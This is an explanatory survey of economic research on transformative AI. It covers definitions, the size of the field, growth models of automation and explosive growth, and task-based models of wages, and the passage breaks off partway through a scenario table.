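# Economists' research on transformative AI: who has published, how much there is, and why it is a small field

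## What transformative AI is, and the claim that few economists study it

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No AI system has yet had an effect that large. Economists who study the possibility ask what it would do to growth, wages, the distribution of income and the structure of firms, and a few ask whether humanity would survive it. They rely heavily on mathematical models because nobody has observed such an economy. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that mainstream economists had not yet begun to analyse the question when Anders Sandberg surveyed models of a technological "singularity" in 2013.

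People disagree about how many economists now work on transformative AI. In April 2026 an online commentator estimated that probably fewer than a dozen take it seriously at all, and partly blamed a low projection of AI's effects by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT. Several people replied that the estimate was far too low, and one called it wrong by orders of magnitude, though one of these critics agreed that the subject remains a niche and was worried about that. The commentator had also concluded from the small amount of published technical work that economists reject the premise, and another reply objected that an economist can accept the premise and still publish nothing about it.

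### Where the threshold lies

Much of the organised activity in the field goes back to three economists, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto. Their 2025 paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, lists nine "Grand Challenges" for economists, ranging from growth and income distribution to safety risks and the transition to transformative AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to at least three to five times its historical average. TFP is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. The growth might come from new goods and production processes, abundant cognitive labour, or new kinds of organisation.

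If TFP normally grows by 1% a year, it doubles in about 70 years. At 3% it doubles in about 23 years, and at 5% in about 14. A range is a slightly odd choice for a minimum, but it seems deliberate. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal write in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a 2024 draft of the agenda, that no single value of any one indicator has to mark a sharp boundary.

Other definitions differ considerably from this one. The draft credits the comparison to the agricultural and industrial revolutions to Holden Karnofsky, who wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2016. It also notes that some observers prefer a much higher bar of at least 30% annual output growth, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. At that rate, an economy doubles in under three years. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper on growth and extinction risk, sets no growth rate. It defines AI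 as transformative once unaided machines can do every economically valuable task better than humans, though it describes the exact definition as somewhat fuzzy. Trammell and Korinek's criterion is that AI makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

These differences determine which papers belong to the literature. A forecast of 4% annual TFP growth describes transformative AI by the agenda's standard but falls far short of the 30% standard. The word "transformative" alone is not a reliable guide either. What appears to be an earlier version of Trammell and Korinek's survey, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, mentions a consultancy report that forecast "a transformative effect on growth", meaning a doubling of growth rates in developed countries.

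Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is different from transformative AI, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Trammell and Korinek define AGI as the ability to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. This definition concerns what a machine can do, whereas AI is transformative because of its effect on the economy, and either could arrive without the other. A system could match people at every kind of desk work while regulators, customers and a shortage of good robots kept output growing at its usual pace. A system that was superb at scientific research but poor at everything else might set off an industrial revolution. Ranking AI by test scores, as psychologists do, is therefore of limited use to economists, and so are definitions based on the share of tasks AI can do. The agenda's draft mentions venture capitalist Vinod Khosla's criterion, AI that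 can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, with the objection that the set of human tasks keeps changing and machines have probably taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800.

Some recent work tries to combine the two ideas. Imas, an economist who moved to Google DeepMind to study the economics of AGI, has announced a project that defines capability thresholds, such as "minimal AGI", by how they transform the economy. Imas also observes that AI agents' abilities have grown exponentially while the wider economy looks almost unchanged, which is a good reason not to infer economic effects directly from capabilities.

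Most economic research on AI is about the systems that firms already have, rather than AGI or TAI. It examines who uses them, which jobs they affect, and how much they raise output. US productivity growth is far from the thresholds above. Syverson (2026) puts it at about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, and thinks AI was probably not the sole cause of the initial acceleration, since it began while AI investment was still small. A paper that fully explained that acceleration would contribute to the economics of AI, but it would count as research on transformative AI only if it also asked what happens when machines can do most of the work.

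### The basic tools, with one example

Nearly every argument in the field starts from a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs. A common form is *Y* = *F*(*AK*, *BL*), where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, computers), *L* is labour, and *A* and *B* represent how productive technology makes capital and labour, respectively. Economists in the field disagree largely about the shape of *F*.

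Take a tiny economy that produces medicines. Machines design molecules and people test them on patients. At the start there are 100 units of design work and 100 units of testing. Then AI makes design ten times as plentiful, while testing stays where it was. What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. (Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that buyers choose when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1%.)

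With an elasticity of 0.5, one version of the standard formula is

*Y* = 1 / (1/design + 1/testing).

With perfect substitutes, where a unit of design is as good as a unit of testing, output is simply the two added together. If each kind of work earns what its last unit adds to output, the results are these:

| | Output, before → after | Labour share, before → after | Labour income, before → after |
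|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 50 → 91 | 50% → 91% | 25 → 83 |
| Perfect substitutes | 200 → 1,100 | 50% → 9% | 100 → 100 |

The labour share is the fraction of income that goes to workers. The same invention raises it to 91% in one row and lowers it to 9% in the other, and the rows differ only in how well design can replace testing. In the upper row, testing has become a bottleneck, a task that stays scarce and so limits output however plentiful everything else becomes. People do the testing, so they receive most of the income. Even infinite design work would only raise output to 100, twice the starting level.

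The growth economists Jones and Tonetti make the general argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that when the elasticity of substitution across tasks is below one, every task is essential. Even with unlimited quantities of every other task, the quantity of the one scarce task limits output. They call these scarce tasks "weak links". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to economists' expectation that weak links will hold back growth for a long time.

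The medicine economy is a small task-based model, in which output comes from tasks and each task is done by people or machines. Such models contain two kinds of substitution that are easy to confuse. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can perfectly replace a worker *within* a task, given enough machines, but the economy cannot easily replace one task *with another*. So one can consistently believe that AI will take over a task entirely and that total output will barely change.

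The upper row holds only while people alone do the testing. If machines also learn to test, and firms can go on building them, people are no longer the bottleneck and the labour share falls towards zero, however badly design substitutes for testing. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, describes economic history as a sequence of bottlenecks. Before industrialisation, land was scarce and the population grew to the limit of what it could support, so labour was not particularly valuable. Industry made capital plentiful and labour scarce, and wages rose. If AI could reproduce human intelligence, labour would no longer be the scarce input, and something else, perhaps land, raw materials or energy, might take its place.

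Many definitions and forecasts depend on TFP. The everyday measure of productivity is output per hour of work. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) describes TFP as a measure that sets output against capital as well as labour. RAND researchers split growth in output per hour into three parts: better-qualified labour, more capital per worker, and a residual, which is TFP. TFP growth equals output growth, minus capital growth weighted by capital's share of income, minus labour growth weighted by labour's share. Economists do not observe TFP directly, but calculate it as what remains after they subtract what they can measure.

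In the medicine economy, the amount of design work could increase tenfold because someone wrote better software for the same computers, which would raise TFP. It could also increase tenfold because the firm bought ten times as many computers. In that case, a careful statistician would attribute the extra output to capital and record no TFP growth.

The agenda's threshold of three times the usual TFP growth could miss one important case. Trammell and Korinek show that once machines can fully replace workers, an economy can grow fast by building more machines, without improving them. In theory, it could go through something like a second Industrial Revolution without reaching the threshold. AI good enough to replace all workers would very likely raise TFP too, so the case is mainly a reason not to treat the threshold as the whole definition of transformative AI.

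### How economists publish

Economists read and cite working papers long before a journal accepts them. Researchers present these papers at seminars, revise them, and often wait years for publication. Trammell and Korinek issued their survey in October 2023 and revised it in September 2025, so two people who cite it may have read rather different texts.

The best-known outlet for such papers in the United States is the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It runs a working paper series for its affiliated researchers and their co-authors, and it holds conferences that often lead to a book. NBER working papers carry prestige because affiliation is selective, but NBER circulates them for discussion and comment, without peer review, according to the notice at the front of Trammell and Korinek's paper. A search of this series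 alone will also miss papers with no affiliated author.

Careers depend more on journals, above all the "top five": the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica*, the *Journal of Political Economy*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and the *Review of Economic Studies*. Economists themselves complain about how much weight hiring and promotion committees give these five. An editor can send a paper to referees or reject it immediately, which is called a desk rejection. Desk rejections save time, but the author usually learns little about what was wrong with the paper, and outsiders don't learn of the rejection because journals don't publish lists of the papers they refuse. A search of published articles therefore can't show whether nobody writes about a topic or editors keep rejecting papers on it.

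The research agenda circulated as a Stanford draft in 2024, became an NBER working paper in 2025, and appeared in 2026 in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing society's magazine. A careless search for work on transformative AI would count it three times, while a search limited to economics journals would miss it.

### What "taking it seriously" can mean

The disagreement over whether only a dozen economists study transformative AI is partly about what counts as studying it. An economist can model transformative AI, think it fairly likely, say in public that it matters, or make it the main subject of a research career, and people do each of these without the others.

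A paper may analyse transformative AI without predicting it. When NBER held a conference on the subject at Stanford in September 2025, Brynjolfsson opened it by asking participants to "suspend disbelief", assume that the technology exists, and think through the consequences for their own specialities. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount this in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* and describe the scenario as one of "non-zero probability", which is a weak claim. They contrast the sixteen resulting analyses with a 2019 NBER volume, which dealt mainly with narrow systems that excelled at specific tasks. Trammell and Korinek likewise decline to say how probable their scenarios are. If writing a paper of this kind counts as studying transformative AI, the claim of April 2026 is false, because the first two parts of the conference volume alone list more than a dozen authors.

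A bibliography of research on transformative AI doesn't show what economists believe about it. An economist might put the chance that it arrives within twenty years at one in three and still publish only on minimum wages. Surveys can find such economists if the questions are precise enough about what is supposed to happen and by when.

Economists' public statements about AI are easy to find but hard to interpret. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a call to prepare for AI's economic effects, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The text, reproduced in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), says "AI may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and describes a transformation that "could" exceed the Industrial Revolution. An economist could sign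 that while thinking the outcome improbable. Acemoglu, whom the April commentator had blamed for stifling the subject, supported the call, apparently without having come to believe in explosive growth. A day later, Guggenheim's *AI's Economic Reckoning* (2026) still described him as a noted sceptic about AI and productivity, though one who considers 10% job displacement within a decade likely.

Korinek is the clearest example of an economist who has made transformative AI a main subject. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, Korinek moved from research on financial crises to research on AI in 2015, and has since written on growth, wages, income distribution and market structure under advanced AI. (Korinek was on leave at Anthropic, an AI developer, when the July statement came out.) Making transformative AI a main subject is a much more demanding standard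 than signing a statement or writing a single chapter, and it is the only one of the four standards that measures a research field. The size of the field is therefore the number of economists who publish research with transformative AI as its main subject. Models, probabilities and public statements need separate counts, and an economist who wrote one paper for the Stanford conference and then went back to studying hospitals belongs with the modellers.

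## Theories of economic growth under transformative AI

For generations, output per person in the richest countries has grown at a fairly steady rate, and workers have received a fairly steady share of income. Growth theorists explain this by noting that investment adds machines but not people, so each extra machine adds less output when there are too few people to work with it. Long-run growth therefore depends on technology that makes people more productive. Advanced AI could change this by doing people's work in production, in the research that improves technology, or in both. Since the 1990s, a small number of papers have modeled when these changes would lead to explosive growth, meaning growth far above historical rates, sometimes with a growth rate that keeps rising.

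### Hanson's machine workers

Robin Hanson, then at the School of Public Health in Berkeley, was early to the question. Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, concluded that growth rates could easily rise tenfold or more. A fuller draft followed, which Trammell and Korinek date to 2001. There Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, uses the production function

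*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.25 × *K*^0.5 × *M*^0.02,

where *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers, *K* is all other capital and *A* is general technology. Economists call this form Cobb–Douglas. The elasticity of substitution between its inputs is exactly one, and each exponent gives the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%.

Labour consists of people plus any machines intelligent enough to do people's jobs. At first such machines cost too much, so nobody builds them, and labour grows only with the population, at 1.5% a year. General technology improves by 1% a year. The price of computers halves every two years, which is a continuous fall of about 35% a year. Steady growth is then

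(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%.

The division by 0.48 captures reinvestment: growth pays for more capital and computers, which add to growth in turn. Once computers are cheap enough to compete for people's jobs, investors build machine workers for as long as they pay. Labour's exponent of 0.25 now belongs with the computers, and growth becomes

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%.

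The world economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Hanson considered these parameters conservative, partly because technological progress in the model doesn't speed up when the economy does. The results depend heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If they fell by only 10% a year, the same formula would give 3.3% growth before machine workers and 16% after, still a fivefold increase.

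Hanson also modelled a case in which people keep some jobs permanently, perhaps because customers like human service. If human work keeps a fifth of labour's exponent, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. The slowdown is small because the model uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which a scarce input slows growth but never caps it. Much of the later literature concerns what happens when jobs are harder to substitute for one another.

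The model does not predict when the change would come. For a date, Hanson's draft cited a separate extrapolation of past world growth, whose median forecast was that the economy would switch around 2025 to doubling every one or two years. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998), an essay from the same period, put a similar switch roughly a century and a half away. The world economy was not doubling every two years in 2025, which counts against the extrapolation but not against the model.

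### When capital can sustain growth alone

A more general production function lets the ease of substitution vary. With equal weights on capital and labour, it is

*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

and ε is the elasticity of substitution. If ε is above 1, ρ is positive. If ε is below 1, ρ is negative. Suppose that labour stays at 1 and technology stands still, so that only capital can change. People invest a share *s* of output, and a share *d* of the machines wears out each year. Capital therefore grows at the rate

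*s* × *Y*/*K* − *d*.

Growth can continue only if *Y*/*K*, the output per machine, stays high enough while machines multiply. Dividing the production function by *K* gives

*Y*/*K* = [½ + ½(1/*K*)^ρ]^(1/ρ).

When ρ is positive, (1/*K*)^ρ shrinks towards zero as machines accumulate, and output per machine approaches (½)^(1/ρ), which is above zero. When ρ is negative, (1/*K*)^ρ grows without limit. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, is also negative, so output per machine falls towards zero. The table shows both cases.

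| Capital | Output if ε = 2 | Per machine | Output if ε = 0.5 | Per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.98 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 0.255 | 2.00 | 0.0002 |
| Limit | none | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |

If people invest 30% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, the economy with an elasticity of 2 ends up growing at 0.3 × 0.25 − 0.05 = 2.5% a year, for ever, with no new technology and no new workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, it stops growing when capital reaches 11 and output 1.83, because all investment then goes into replacing worn-out machines. (At exactly 1, output per machine also falls to zero, so capital alone cannot sustain growth there either.)

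An elasticity above 1 is necessary for this kind of growth but doesn't guarantee it. At an investment rate of 20%, the first economy would also stop growing, since 0.2 × 0.25 only just covers the wear. Even 2.5% growth is hardly explosive, and for explosive growth the machines have to improve as well. If technology doubles what each machine can do, long-run growth rises from 2.5% to 10%, and a second doubling raises it to 25%. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the extreme case of perfect substitutes with robots whose number doubles in one year and triples in the next.

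Rapid growth does not require capital to replace labour everywhere. Trammell and Korinek discuss an economy in which machines can build machines without workers, but making consumer goods still requires labour. In the Cobb–Douglas case, consumption grows rapidly and the labour share stays constant, though they set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, looked for signs that the world was approaching the first kind of economy. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* came out as an NBER working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021. Nordhaus's model assumes that capital can easily replace labour and that technology advances at a rate set outside the model, so capital accumulation drives the acceleration and research plays no special part. If that process had begun, growth would be rising, capital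 would be taking a larger share of income, and information technology would be making up a larger share of the capital stock. According to Trammell and Korinek's summary, Nordhaus found that growth was not rising, information technology's share was not soaring, and the rise in capital's share was small enough to have other causes. One of the two has since extended the data to 2025 and found the same result. Trammell and Korinek also cite a 2022 review of the evidence by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues for the view that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is still no higher than 1.

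But the elasticity can eventually change even if machines don't improve quickly. Hanson's argument, which Trammell and Korinek develop, is that if people can build machines that do all work at *some* price, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. Suppose a robot costs a hundred times as much as the worker it replaces. If wages grow by 2% a year and the robot never gets cheaper, it breaks even after about 230 years. On this argument, ordinary growth would eventually bring about full automation, and fast AI progress determines whether it happens soon.

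### Automation that leaves growth unchanged

A theory of AI should explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode. An earlier model by Joseph Zeira could not, because in it each newly automated task raises both the growth rate and capital's share of income, so both should have climbed steadily since the steam engine. Aghion, Jones and Jones offered an explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, which they circulated in October 2017 and published in an NBER volume in 2019.

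Their model is task-based, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks, so any task can become a bottleneck. Automation makes capital less powerful in this model because it spreads the existing capital over more tasks, while it concentrates the existing workers on fewer. If half of the remaining human tasks are automated, each one left gets twice as many workers. Automation therefore acts like an improvement in labour, which is the scarce input.

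If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year and the elasticity is 0.5, the effectiveness of labour rises by 2% a year. Machines do 63% of all tasks after a century and 95% after three centuries, yet growth still approaches 2% a year. In Aghion and colleagues' simulation, capital's share of income levels off at about a third even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%. Machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend only a limited part of their income on them, however many there are. The economist William Baumol described the same pattern in the 1960s, when slowly improving services were taking up a growing share of spending.

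The result is elegant, but it requires automation to be the only kind of progress. Machines also get better at tasks they already do, and when Aghion and colleagues add such improvements, either growth or capital's share generally rises over time. They can roughly reproduce the historical record by alternating thirty years of automation with thirty years of none, but they chose that pattern to fit the record.

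They then apply the same approach to research. If machines gradually take over research tasks, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, and the stock of ideas can keep growing at a constant rate without population growth. Complete automation allows two more extreme possibilities. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Since no real economy can produce infinite output, a Type II result means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

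Full automation of goods production gives a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at any given time, if technology keeps improving at a constant rate. Full automation of research gives a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time, if past discoveries make new ones easier. With Cobb–Douglas production, enough automation across goods and research together can cause a Type II explosion, even if neither is fully automated. The paper's last example is an AI that improves its own intelligence. If production also needs physical tasks, infinite intelligence has limited effects unless the AI can work out how to do those tasks much better.

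Aghion and colleagues list several reasons why this might not happen. People may turn out to be indispensable for something. Good ideas may be running out, in which case AI may be a better fisherman but "would not change what is in the pond". Physics may limit an essential process. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, but the laws of thermodynamics leave power stations little room for improvement. Innovation could also slow down because firms invest in an invention expecting to profit before someone supersedes it. If AI shortens that period towards zero, nobody has a reason to pay for the human part of the research.

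Seth Benzell and Philip Trammell evaluated *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* for The Unjournal, which publishes signed evaluations of research. Benzell gave the paper 80 out of 100 overall and Trammell gave it 92, with 90% intervals of 70–90 and 80–100. Benzell thought it worthy of a top field journal and Trammell of a top journal in economics. Both gave its methods 80. Trammell called it the best economics paper yet published on the subject, but complained that it had more than the usual share of mistakes. One was a false step in the proof that partial automation can produce a Type II explosion. Trammell supplied a correct proof, and the annotated copy on Charles Jones's website now also links to one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

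These opinions come from two people who work on automation, one of whom co-wrote the main survey of the field, so they show how specialists regard the paper, not how economists in general do. Their criticisms are more informative than their scores. Trammell objected that the paper plays down its most radical implication, that completely automating both production and research *always* gives a Type II explosion, however quickly ideas become harder to find. He suspected the reason was that many economists would react badly to models in which capital thoroughly replaces labour.

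Benzell objected mainly to the assumption of a constant saving rate, which the derivation above also uses. Young workers save out of their wages and retired people spend, so if automation moves income from the young to the old, investment can fall by enough to leave later generations poorer, even with better technology. Trammell and Korinek show that an investor with ordinary preferences would not cut saving quickly enough to stop an explosion, because the returns on saving become enormous. But their proof follows a single investor through time, and Benzell's mechanism depends on who receives the income, so the proof doesn't fully answer the objection. The three authors replied that they agreed with all the evaluators' points.

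### When research speeds up research

In a model that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the growth rate of technology depends on research effort *R* and on how much people have already discovered:

growth of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra research. It is usually below 1 because research teams often duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and *c* is a constant. If only people do research and their number is fixed, growth slows because *A*^(−β) falls as *A* rises. Keeping growth steady then requires a growing population.

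Suppose AI takes over the research. The effort then depends on the stock of machines, and better technology produces more machines. If *R* grows in proportion to *A*, one can replace *R* with *A*, and the equation becomes

growth of *A* = *c* × *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *c* × *A*^(λ−β).

Every advance raises the growth rate if λ exceeds β, because the exponent is then positive, and lowers it if β exceeds λ. In the table, technology starts at a level of 1 and initially grows at 2% a year. The exponent is 0.5 when λ = 0.75 and β = 0.25, and −0.5 when the values are swapped. Each cell gives the growth rate when technology reaches a certain level and the number of years it takes to get there.

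| Level of technology | λ − β = 0.5 | λ = β | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8%, year 29 | 2%, year 35 | 1.4%, year 41 |
| 4 | 4%, year 50 | 2%, year 69 | 1%, year 100 |
| 16 | 8%, year 75 | 2%, year 139 | 0.5%, year 300 |
| 100 | 20%, year 90 | 2%, year 230 | 0.2%, year 900 |

In the left-hand column, technology is *A* = 1/(1 − 0.01*t*)² after *t* years, which becomes infinite in year 100. In the right-hand column, it is *A* = (1 + 0.01*t*)², which keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year. The columns barely differ for the first few decades, and a statistician with data from only the first doubling would have trouble telling them apart.

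Technology can advance a great deal even while its growth is slowing. Suppose automating research multiplies research effort so much that technology starts growing at 20% a year, with λ − β still at −0.5. Growth halves within ten years, but by then technology is four times as good, which would have taken a century in the slower version. Trammell and Korinek consider such a burst quite possible. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers, and that this capacity has doubled about every ten months.

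Economists usually estimate λ and β as a ratio, and growth accelerates when λ/β is above 1. Trammell and Korinek report an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of about 1/3 for the economy as a whole. At that ratio, automating research alone would not produce an explosion, or even sustain exponential growth with a constant population. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, which is a large proportional increase but not one comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

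Other estimates are higher. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that research looks less productive than it is because it drew in less able people as it expanded. After correcting for this, they get a ratio of about 3/5. AI would avoid this decline in ability because one can copy the best model. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the semiconductor research workforce, which implies a ratio of 5. The ratio for software also seems to be above 1, since the computation needed for many AI capabilities has roughly halved each year while the number of researchers has grown more slowly. The chip and software figures could be misleading, because the calculation credits researchers in those fields with gains that came from discoveries made elsewhere.

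Ratios estimated from human research may also not apply to machines. Human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger system, which might raise λ. A model that can consider more combinations of ideas at once might lower β. On the other hand, AI may need information that only real economic activity generates, such as records of what workers learn on the job, in which case a lack of data would hold back even a very large number of AI researchers.

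A rival school of growth theory doubts the equation. In some of its models, experiments have to be done in sequence, so beyond a certain point adding researchers does not speed up research. Automation then brings growth to its maximum rate sooner but does not raise that maximum. The historical record is compatible with both schools, since technology has advanced at a steady rate for a century while the number of researchers grew enormously.

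### Automating production and research together

Full automation of research or of production leaves people as a bottleneck in the other. When machines do both, better technology raises output, output pays for more machines, and machines produce more technology. Trammell and Korinek, whose survey began as an Oxford working paper in 2020 and reached the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, give a condition for the partly automated case in their September 2025 revision. Let α be capital's exponent in a Cobb–Douglas production function and ξ its exponent in research. Growth explodes if

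ξ / (1 − α) > β.

The fraction 1/(1 − α) is the multiplier from reinvestment. If α is 1/3 and ξ is also 1/3, the left-hand side is 0.5, so growth explodes only if β is below 0.5. If both exponents are 1/2, the left-hand side is 1. As production approaches full automation, α approaches 1 and the left-hand side grows without limit, so growth explodes whatever the value of β. Trammell wanted Aghion and colleagues to make this their headline result.

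Land and natural resources are an obvious limit on growth because nobody can make more of them. Trammell and Korinek point out that resources earn less than 5% of income and that humanity uses less than 1/5,000 of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. If the resource share stayed at 5% and machines did everything else, α could rise only to 0.95, which would raise the multiplier from about 1.5 today to 20. If technology grew at a constant 1% a year, output would then grow at a constant 20%. Land would keep the growth rate from rising further, but growth that fast would still be transformative. If research were automated too, an exponent ξ of only 0.1 would be enough for an explosion if β were below 2. These results assume that resources stay moderately easy to replace. If they became indispensable in the way that testing was in the medicine economy, growth would eventually depend on learning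 to use them more efficiently.

In *The Hardware-Software Model* (2019), Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics instead divides the inputs to production into hardware, which performs physical actions, and software, the instructions that direct them. Muscles and machines supply the hardware, while human thought and computer code supply the software. Every product needs both. Machines can replace people within either category, but instructions cannot replace actions. As long as production needs some human thought, thought is the bottleneck. If AI can supply all the instructions, people can copy them almost free of charge, and hardware, including the computers that run the code, becomes the scarce input. Even very good software might therefore change less than expected if robots and chips are in short supply.

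Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed treatment of the feedback from AI to AI research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They replace the single technology *A* with a network of sectors, in which research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. Automation strengthens a technological loop, in which better tools improve research, and an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to become harder to find. A sector whose growth would fade in isolation can therefore grow explosively as part of the network.

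In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Most of the difference from the hundred years in the table above comes from the starting speed. In the simple equation, the time to a singularity is 1 divided by the product of the exponent, λ − β, and the initial growth rate. Technology that grows at 2% a year with an exponent of 0.5 takes a century. If a technology already doubles its efficiency every year, as AI software roughly has, a smaller exponent of 0.24 gets there in six years. The prediction is therefore very sensitive to whether the exponent is slightly above or slightly below zero. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but that is a substantial assumption.

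Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that a true singularity is harder to reach than such models suggest, and that theorists have neglected growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord notes that if designing, training and testing a better AI always takes some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds of improvement fit into any decade, and output stays finite. The difference may matter little in practice, because an economy could change beyond recognition well before anyone could tell which kind of growth was under way.

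New papers are still appearing. The EconPapers list of *NBER Working Papers*, updated on 4 December 2026, includes Oded Galor's *The Third Great Transition*, on the shift from "human-bound" to autonomous AI-driven innovation. It also includes Jones and Tonetti's paper on weak links, which gives dates for several possible growth paths.

### Conditions, and whether they hold

The models give surprisingly similar conditions for explosive growth. It follows if machines can replace people in all the essential tasks of production and keep improving. Automating research alone can also produce it, if each advance makes further advances easier by more than the depletion of ideas makes them harder. If people or resources remain indispensable somewhere, their scarcity limits growth. These are mathematical results, so an economist who finds the conclusion absurd has to reject at least one assumption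 and can identify which.

More algebra won't settle whether these assumptions will hold. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour come from an economy in which machines cannot do most jobs, and the elasticity could change once they can. Estimates of the ratio of λ to β come from human researchers. Ruan (2026) reviews the literature in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* and reasonably calls the predicted paths of output "radically assumption-sensitive". Economists who accept the same equations can therefore expect quite different futures. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links have gone, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites this as a reason to expect modest effects in the medium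 term, although Jones also thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era.

Economic data may not resolve the disagreement in time. Nordhaus's indicators would give some warning if capital were gradually replacing labour across the economy. But Trammell and Korinek note that a growth explosion starting in automated research might not show up in the statistics until it was well under way. Ordinary growth figures are therefore consistent with such an explosion being imminent or never happening.

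## Theories of work, wages and firms

Growth models describe total output, so they don't show whether an ordinary person could live on a wage. In many of them, the labour share falls towards zero once machines can do everything, but a tiny share of an enormous economy might still provide a good living. The economists in this section ask what a person earns when a machine can do the same job. Their answers range from steadily rising wages to wages that collapse within a few years.

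### When automation outruns investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so every task is essential. The set of tasks is fixed, and a new occupation such as prompt engineering only combines old tasks in a new way. This rules out the usual hope that technology will create new work for people.

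If *m* is the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* is capital per worker and the elasticity is 0.5, the model gives

*Y* = 1 / [*m*²/*K* + (1 − *m*)²] and wage = *Y*² × (1 − *m*)².

With ten units of capital per worker, the results are:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
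| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation is at first very good for workers, because the tasks left to them are the bottleneck. Once more than 70% of tasks are automated, too many people crowd into too few tasks. At 91%, some of them have to return to tasks that machines also do, where an hour of work earns only as much as a unit of capital. Output rises throughout. Wages fall more steeply when tasks are harder to substitute for one another. With an elasticity of 0.2, they drop by about 85% as the automated share goes from roughly 83% to 91%. Twenty years of rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

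The table holds capital fixed, but automation makes investment more profitable, and more machines per worker make human work scarce again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's calibration, capital can eventually grow by 18% a year. If the tasks left to people shrink by 1% a year, wages grow by 2%. If they shrink by 9% a year, wages grow by 18%, the fastest possible rate. Wage growth falls to 6% if the tasks shrink by 15% a year, and wages collapse if they shrink by more than 18%.

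They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without ever finishing | Grow at about 2% a year, with output |
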